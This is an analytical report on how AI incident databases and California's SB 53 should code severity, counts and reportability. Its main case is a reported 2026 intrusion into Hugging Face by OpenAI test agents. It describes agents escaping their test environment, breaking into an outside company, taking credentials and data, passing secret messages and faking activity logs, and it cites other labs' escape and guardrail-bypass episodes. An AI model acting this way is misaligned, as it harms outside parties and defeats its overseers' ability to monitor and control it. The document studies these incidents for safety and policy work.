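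The 58% figure is a poor guide to agent failures. Many of the study's incidents involve deepfakes or the use of personal data, and an accidental database deletion might not have qualified for inclusion. The study's closest category to Railway's immediate deletion is a lack of fail-safe measures, which the researchers found in only four incidents.

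## The Hugging Face intrusion and the coding of potential severity

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of its users probably noticed nothing, whereas PocketOS's customers felt the damage from its incident within a day. The agents did some harm and came close to doing more, but a record with one severity field can capture only the actual harm or the potential harm.

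### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has stronger safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks got onto the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and went looking for the answers at Hugging Face. No person directed them to do so. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the research organization METR and a Redwood Research contractor, also describes a multi-day hack that agents coordinated on the board.

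Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not whose. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and announced it the next day. Between the two announcements, a coder could easily have assumed the attacker was a criminal and entered "harm intended".

The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took credentials for several internal systems.

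### Harm done and harm avoided

The table combines both companies' accounts.

| Affected party | Harm that happened | Harm that neither company found |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents took internal data, code and credentials, and staff had to rebuild servers | Tampering with its published software |
| Its customers | Agents accessed five datasets, apparently linked to the test, and some search metadata | Tampering with public models, or access to other customers' content |
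| Users of other services | Agents used four accounts on four services | A wider compromise of those services |
| OpenAI | Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in related activity | Any effect on customer data or products |

The intrusion began as a test, but it counts as realized harm under AIR's rule because it affected a company that had not agreed to take part. This classification does not determine whether the law required OpenAI to report the intrusion.

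Agents copied some private evaluation data into public datasets on Hugging Face. They encrypted at least one archive before posting it, which limits the exposure, but it is still uncertain whether anyone else read the rest, so a coder should enter "unknown" for that part of the harm.

The first accounts also misstated which harm had occurred and which had only been possible. In its statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's "production database". SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, a security vendor's summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, reports that network restrictions blocked the agents from the main production database and that the agents read the five datasets from a separate internal one. A coder who relied on the July 21 statement would have recorded a breach of the production database that the restrictions had prevented,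 so each severity entry needs the date of its evidence.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that by September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources, who said the incidents included attempts to bypass guardrails, escape test environments and hijack websites, and that most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

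The total includes both successful and failed attempts, in both internal tests and the real world. Some of the tests were deliberate efforts to make a model misbehave. The examples below show how much the four combinations differ. Of these examples, only the leak of users' images is a reported event.

| | Attempt failed | Attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Stayed inside a test** | A model tries to leave its test environment and can't | A model gets past a monitor, with no effect outside the test |
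| **Reached the real world** | An agent tries to break into a website and can't | OpenAI agents leak 53 images from ChatGPT users |

Most episodes in the top row would count as issues or test results under the AIID's rules, so comparing the Axios total with the roughly 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker can't establish how many AI incidents the public databases miss. They probably miss many, but the comparison doesn't support a figure of over 90%.

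The Hugging Face intrusion started in the top row and ended in the bottom one, so it also shows why coders need to record both where an event begins and where it ends.

### What to count

A single event can produce very different totals. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, which covers just over four days in July.

| Unit | Count for the Hugging Face intrusion |
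|---|---|
| Recovered actions | About 17,600 |
| Clusters of related actions | About 6,280 |
| Server processes on which agents ran code | 41 |
| OpenAI models involved | 2 |
| Campaigns | 1 |

Two intrusions of this size would be enough to produce "tens of thousands of incidents" if a company counted each action as an incident, but the same phrase would describe a far more serious problem if the company counted campaigns.

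Reports of other tests use different units again, so their counts can't be meaningfully added. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 "actions" by two models. Anthropic found three "incidents", one for each outside organization that its models had hacked during tests. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) puts all three organizations in one record.

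For public databases, AIR's rule of one record per campaign is the best of these options, with the number of actions and affected parties in separate fields. A company studying its own tests would do better to count runs, because each run has a clear beginning and end and the company knows how many there were.

### What to divide by

A count should also be compared with the number of occasions on which the behavior could have happened. Mills points out that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage can amount to tens of thousands of episodes. A company that tests more, or monitors its tests more closely, will find more misbehavior even if its models are no worse.

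Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a rate instead. Mills reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but these were adversarial experiments in which the task could not be solved any other way. Suppose a company conducts 500,000 runs, including 10,000 of this kind. At 1.5%, the model would try to escape in 150 of those 10,000 runs. Applying the rate to all 500,000 would give 7,500 attempts, 50 times as many.

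The result matters despite the adversarial condition, because real users also set impossible tasks, often without realizing it. OpenAI's agents, too, met tasks that may have had no known solution. Before the intrusion, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. But a rate measured on such tasks is weak evidence of the rate on other tasks.

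Safeguards also change the rate. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. A rate measured with safeguards off therefore can't be applied to the public product.

An incident rate can mislead even when its denominator is published. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company found the three incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. But the OECD's generated summary attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. If only 1,000 of the runs had such a misconfiguration, the rate among them would be about one in 333. That rate would be closer to how often the models cause a breach when one is possible, while one in 47,000 describes Anthropic's testing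 as a whole.

A usable entry would therefore read something like "15 escape attempts in 1,000 runs, on tasks that required an escape, with production safeguards off". The number of successful attempts should have its own entry.

### Misbehavior that users report

Outsiders can collect what users post about AI, though they can't see companies' test runs. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organization, searched X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They collected posts that contained screenshots of AI conversations or shared links to them, scored the posts on a nine-point rubric, merged duplicate reports, and counted incidents that scored at least 5.

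The researchers identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,420 transcripts. Not all of these were covert schemes, because the count includes "scheming-related" behavior, such as a model openly ignoring an instruction. The score reflects how clear the evidence of such behavior is. A harmless lie in a complete transcript could score higher than a destructive act in a cropped screenshot, so a database should not import the score as a measure of severity.

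About 0.4% of transcripts became incidents, but this isn't the rate at which AI systems scheme, because the researchers used search terms related to AI and scheming, and people rarely post about agents that follow instructions. The trend is more informative. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the topic doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. Wider use of agents might explain it, but nobody knows how many conversations took place each month.

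In a search this large, even a low rate of scoring errors can produce many false incidents. If the rubric wrongly accepted one transcript in 1,000, and none were duplicates, about 183 of the 698 incidents would be false. The most useful measure of agreement here is how often two coders put the same post on the same side of the threshold. A figure for all the transcripts would be misleadingly high, because nearly all of them fall below the threshold.

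### Recording actual and potential severity

Two-part coding rates each event twice, once for the harm that happened and once for the harm that could credibly have happened if a barrier had failed. Suppose the scale has four levels: none, minor, moderate (substantial harm that one organization can repair) and severe (lasting harm, or harm to many people or organizations). The actual severity of the Hugging Face intrusion would be moderate, because private data left the company and staff had to rebuild servers, but neither company has reported lasting harm to customers.

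To rate potential severity, the coder should imagine removing one barrier at a time and keep everything else as it was, including what the agents were apparently trying to do. Otherwise, the rating tends toward the worst outcome the coder can imagine.

| What did not happen | What stopped it | Credible outcome otherwise | Potential severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reading the main database | Hugging Face's network restrictions | Exposure of private records unrelated to the test | Severe | Medium |
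| A longer intrusion | Hugging Face's detection and response | About six more days of access | At least moderate | Medium |
| Agents' code entering Hugging Face's software | Unknown | Unauthorized code running in production | Severe | Low |
| An OpenAI test loading a software image that an agent had swapped | No known barrier | An agent cheating on its task | Minor | High |

The main database is the clearest example. The agents tried to connect to it, and the restrictions blocked them. They were looking for test answers, so the coder should not assume that they would have deleted or sold anything, but exposing other people's private records would still be a serious harm. The coder's confidence is only medium because the account of the barrier is secondhand, the agents might have needed another credential to read the data, and the database's contents are inferred.

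The estimate of six more days comes from the two companies' timelines. The last action Hugging Face reconstructed was on July 13, and OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. Without Hugging Face's response, the agents might have kept their access until July 19, unless the test had ended first.

The other two rows show why the barrier needs its own field. Agents altered a private code repository and opened a draft request to add their change to the software. The request was closed without a merge, but it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether a person or an agent closed it. If an agent closed it after getting what it wanted, no barrier stopped the agents. The swapped image did no damage because, by luck, no test loaded it, so there is no reason to expect the same result next time.

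The AIID's near-harm rule usually excludes harm that a built-in safeguard prevented. The rule would be hard to apply to the database because Hugging Face's restrictions were safeguards that worked as designed, but they were not built into OpenAI's agents. Recording who owned each safeguard would let researchers apply the rule whether or not they count such restrictions as built-in.

### Two different counterfactuals

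Potential severity is easy to confuse with the but-for test because both require the coder to imagine something that did not happen. The coder imagines the incident without the AI system when applying the but-for test, and with the AI system but without the safeguard when coding potential severity.

One of Atherton and McGregor's examples of near harm is a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops before the victim transfers the money. Suppose the scammer asked for $50,000 and could not have persuaded the victim without the clone. The table shows the victim's loss in each case.

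| | Employee intervenes | Employee does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **With the cloned voice** | $0 | $50,000 |
| **Without the cloned voice** | $0 | $0 |

The victim lost nothing, so the actual financial harm is zero. The potential severity is the $50,000 in the top row. The coder has to compare the two figures in the right-hand column to find out how much of that potential loss depended on AI. If an ordinary phone call would also have fooled the victim, both figures would be $50,000, and the potential severity would be the same even though the AI made no difference.

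Philosophers have studied the comparison with and without an event in detail. On what they call the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been:

harm = how well off they would have been without the event − how well off they are

Hugging Face was clearly worse off that July than it would have been without OpenAI's test. But this counterfactual account of harm has difficulty with cases where several causes could each have produced the same result. OpenAI's agents repeated one another's work, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an exploit that the research model's agents had already used. If any one agent had been absent, Hugging Face might have been just as badly off, which would imply that no agent harmed it. For such cases, the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed looking for the smallest group whose members together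 made the difference. Coders should therefore consider what would have happened without all the agents in the test, rather than without one agent or one model.

Later benefits from an incident cause a different problem for coders. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used and improved its alerts. If a criminal would otherwise have exploited those flaws in August, the intrusion may have left the company better off overall. It still lost private data and staff time in July. Coders should record those losses as harm and the repairs as a response, without trying to calculate the net effect.

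OpenAI has made a third kind of claim, about what would have happened with a safeguard added rather than removed. It says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim belongs in a field for prevention. It is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the intrusion to improve its monitoring of this type of behavior.

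### Whether potential severity is worth coding

The most obvious objection to coding potential severity is that coders have to speculate. One might consider only exposed records, while another might imagine agents tampering with models that millions of people download. The sources may not do much to settle the difference, since often only the company that owned a barrier can describe it, and that company has a reason to say it worked.

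Agreement between coders on potential severity would probably be low. The two experts in the MIT tracker's pilot had a kappa of only 0.31 for actual severity, and coders rating potential severity would also have to agree on a barrier and an outcome. If two coders chose the same barrier 80% of the time, then the same outcome 70% of the time, and then the same severity level 70% of the time, they would agree on all three in only 39% of cases.

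Records of potential harm could also far outnumber records of realized harm. If a database accepted 30,000 test episodes and coders rated even 10% of them as potentially severe, it would gain 3,000 potentially severe entries, compared with 184 records of realized harm in all of AIR. Coding all 30,000 episodes at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

The best argument for a potential severity field is that recording only realized harm misses early warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A log of realized harm would have contained little or nothing at that point. OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

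A severity field might not have changed that decision, but it would have required someone to write down what was keeping the agents away from other companies' systems and what would happen if that failed. Those questions were worth asking in June, even if two people would have rated the severity differently.

Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The number of unreported cases may be large. Matias and Zhang write that after the July intrusion, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

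On balance, databases should record potential severity, but only for events that affected an outside party or would have done so if one more barrier had failed. Coders should leave the rating blank unless they can name a credible outcome and cite a source showing either what prevented it or that no barrier existed. Routine test failures should go in a table of failure rates, with one row per test. Totals of harm should use only actual severity. A second coder should rate potential severity for a sample of events so that readers can judge how reliable the ratings are. Until someone measures how well the coders agree, investigators can use the ratings to choose which cases to read, but the ratings aren't reliable enough to rank companies or track trends.

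## California's frontier AI law and the fields of incident databases

Editors choose which near misses go into a database, but the law determines which ones a company must report to the government. The Hugging Face intrusion was an early test of California's frontier AI law, the first of its kind in the United States, and a state official concluded that the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold. The law's definitions leave out facts that a database should record and depend on others that only the developer is likely to know.

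### What the statute requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A frontier model, under this law, is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

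- **Weights:** someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's trained parameters without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

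A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also (1) give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or (3) evade the control of its developer or user.

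The law's damage threshold applies to a "single incident." If an agent caused $20 million in damage at each of 100 companies, the $2 billion total would pass the threshold only if the state treated the attacks as one incident rather than 100. Database editors face the same problem when they divide events into records.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report form must have fields for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The statute doesn't require a field for the date of discovery, so a report with only the required entries would not show whether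 it was on time.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can file reports. The law exempts developers' reports from public records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymized totals each year, but database editors may not be able to match those totals to their own records. They also can't assume that nobody filed a report just because none is public.

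### Applying the clauses to the intrusion

Three of the four clauses are fairly easy to apply to the intrusion. The table lists what the agents did separately from the consequence or risk that the law also requires.

| Clause | Conduct | Consequence or risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No reported theft of a frontier model's weights | No reported death or injury | Not met |
| Catastrophe | Unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of control | No reported casualties, and no sign of a $1 billion loss | Not met |
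| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents | No reported death or injury | Not met |
| Deception | Probably present | Increase in catastrophic risk open to dispute | Unclear |

The agents' conduct matched two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was far too small to qualify. The injury requirement in the weights clause excludes even more incidents. If the agents had copied the weights of OpenAI's most capable model and posted them online, the clause would still not have applied unless someone was injured as a result.

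Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported this in September 2026 and explained that the law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations. A Cal OES spokesperson told the site that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

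That explanation is right about the limited set but overstates the exclusion for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. In the statute, the exclusion appears only in the deception clause and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply unless the test plan also invited the agents to deceive OpenAI's own staff.

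The evidence of deception is fairly strong. Mission Local, citing the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A coder would still need to know whether they did this to mislead OpenAI or for another reason, such as making a failed task look finished.

It is harder to tell whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that it did, because agents that hide their activity while breaking into another company might do the same at a hospital or a power plant. But these agents were looking for test answers, and an incident involving five datasets is far smaller than a billion-dollar loss. The statute doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as "material" or what to compare it with. Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but reasonable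 people could judge the risk differently.

He also spoke before the METR and Redwood investigators published their findings in late August. A coder who entered "not reportable" on August 10 should have reviewed that entry a few weeks later, even if it ended up unchanged.

If the deception clause did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI is considered to have discovered the incident. A report would have been due by July 12 if counted from the June 27 security alert about the agents' message board, or by August 4 if counted from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

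### The argument over amending the law

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". In July Wiener told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, although the work was unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion.

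Wiener is plausibly right. SB 1047 would have required developers to report autonomous model behavior that no user had requested and that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. But officials would still have had to decide whether the risk had increased, and the same question makes SB 53's deception clause hard to apply. Wiener was also running for Congress when he made the claim and had an interest in defending his original bill.

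On August 21, OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) quotes OpenAI's request that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger security throughout a model's development. Its description of the conduct to be monitored fits the Hugging Face intrusion almost exactly and doesn't require an injury.

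However, in the passages Engadget quotes, OpenAI does not ask California to widen the definition of a critical safety incident. If legislators added only the monitoring duty, a company could detect a breach like this one and still not have to report it to the state.

The chief executive Darren Kimura raises another objection, that OpenAI's competitors may be less able to absorb the costs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). This is a fair concern about monitoring, because OpenAI itself described "great cost and delays" from its new safeguards. It is a weaker objection to wider reporting, because a company that has already found a breach can describe it fairly cheaply.

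Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization. They call SB 53 a critical first step but conclude that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They also treat how incident reports are sorted as one of the early design choices that will shape the system for years. The report discloses that several contributors have since moved to Cal OES, OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is not entirely an outside view.

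No amendment to the incident definition appears to have passed by early December 2026. OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills. Newsom had signed bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*), and his deadline for the rest was September 30 (WilmerHale, 2026, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*). Lawmakers were still calling for more safeguards at a hearing in October (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

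Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. The required review doesn't include "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", so legislators would have to take up those definitions on their own initiative. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated", but that is only partly true of its incident rules.

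### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the intrusion under older and broader laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. This theory doesn't require 50 casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and depends more on what OpenAI knew, did and told people.

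*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000 per defendant, although it could count violations differently. The court order would probably matter much more to OpenAI than the money.

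Opening 80 new incident records in a database would be a mistake. The figure of 80 comes from one side's account of what the other side said, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The opening of the complaint does not define "loss of control". The 80 could be separate campaigns, test runs or brief escapes that affected nobody, and one of them may be the Hugging Face intrusion. An editor could put the number in one issue record, marked "alleged admission, unit unknown", and open an incident record when a source describes a particular event.

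OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the statement as Smalley quotes it, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes the figure of 80. At least one other lab, Anthropic, has had similar incidents, but that doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls.

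The METR and Redwood report can't settle that allegation either. Mission Local reports that the investigators examined only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. A coder can use their report as evidence of what the agents did in those 18 days. The lawsuit's claims are still allegations, though the case might eventually produce better evidence of what OpenAI knew.

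### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined incidents more broadly, so that a model's unrequested autonomous behavior could be reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the final version largely follows California's definitions. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

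Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the Act, which include reporting serious incidents.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Main deadlines | Application |
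|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life or limb | Since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same four kinds | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | High-risk rules postponed, see below |
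| EU code | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Underlying duties since August 2, 2025, enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems. In 2026 the EU moved to postpone the main rules for those systems, to December 2, 2027 for most and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

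The RAISE Act did not cover the intrusion because it was not yet in force, and Article 73 did not because OpenAI's test agents were not the kind of high-risk system it covers. The EU code comes closest to covering it because the code includes cyberattacks and does not require an injury. If the code applied, a report would have been due by July 25, five days after OpenAI linked the breach to its agents. It is unclear whether the code applied, because it concerns models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release one of the two models involved.

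The California and EU rules also differ on deaths linked to chatbots. Even if a court found that ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death, SB 53's loss-of-control clause would probably not cover it, since the chatbot was answering a user in the ordinary way. A similar death in the EU could fall under the code's 10-day reporting deadline. A list of serious AI harms based on California's critical safety incidents would therefore miss the cases that have led to many of the lawsuits.

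Signatories to the code should also report information that would be more useful to a database: the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, an analysis of the root cause, and relevant patterns such as data on near misses. California's form needs only four items, just one of which is a description.

### From legal clauses to database fields

Editors can break each legal clause into smaller facts and record them whether or not the law applies. The table lists these facts for SB 53. "Developer only" marks evidence that outsiders are unlikely to find unless the developer publishes it, a court orders its release or someone leaks it.

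| Legal clause | Field | Existing fields | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether anyone accessed, altered or copied the weights | No dedicated field | Access logs, developer only unless the weights appear online |
| Weights, loss of control | Deaths and injuries | CSET, MIT tracker | Police, medical and court records |
| Catastrophe | Number of casualties and size of the loss | Partly, through MIT severity levels | Court filings, insurance claims, company accounts |
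| Catastrophe | What the model did and how much oversight it had | Partly, through AIR's autonomy level | Action logs, victim's security records |
| Loss of control | Which limit the model got past | Partly, through AIR's safeguard outcome | Developer's and victim's logs |
| Deception | What was false and whom it misled | No dedicated field | Logs and model reasoning, developer only |
| Deception | Whether this was a test, and what it was meant to elicit | Partly, through CSET's questions on tests | Test plan, developer only |
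| Deception | Risk estimate before and after the event | No dedicated field | Internal risk assessment, developer only |
| Deadline | Date of discovery | No dedicated field | Alerts and staff messages, developer only |
| Covered model | Computing operations used in training | No dedicated field | Developer's statement or an outside estimate |

Existing schemes cover the consequences of an incident best. They have the most gaps on the law's deception clause, which is also the clause that matters most for the Hugging Face intrusion. A field for deception has to record who was misled, because the law counts only deception of the frontier model's developer. Replit's agent gave Jason Lemkin false information about recovering his database, but the clause would not cover this because Lemkin was a user.

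It would be more practical for editors to use the ten fields only when a frontier model escapes a limit or breaches another organization's systems. For a deepfake or a wrongful arrest, nearly all the deception entries would be "not applicable". If only the developer has the evidence for a value, editors should mark it unknown and give "developer only" as the reason. A researcher could then count how many incidents remain unresolved for that reason, which would help legislators decide what to make reportable.

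### Recording the legal judgment separately

A database could instead add a single yes-or-no field, "critical safety incident". The Hugging Face intrusion would be coded "no" on the state's reading, and the record would omit the fact that agents took private data from another company without anyone directing them. Readers could also mistake "no" for a finding that the incident was minor.

Whether an event is reportable also depends on the jurisdiction and can change when legislators amend a law. Suppose a database records 100 loss-of-control events in 2026 and another 100 in 2027. Each year, 2 of them injure someone and 30 others breach an outside company's systems. If California started requiring reports of such breaches in January 2027, the number of reportable events would rise from 2 to 32, although the events were no worse. If the database had separate fields for injuries and breaches,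 a researcher could apply the new rule to the 2026 events and count 32 in that year too.

Each legal judgment should therefore have its own entry that gives the law and its version, the clause, the answer, who made the judgment, when and on what basis. For the intrusion, one entry would read "SB 53 as enacted, not met, Cal OES official, August 10, 2026, statement at a hearing". A coder who had read the later evidence could add "deception clause, unclear, increase in risk disputed" under a new date without deleting the official's answer. If a court rules on the question, that should become a third entry, and the descriptive fields should change only if new facts emerge in the case.
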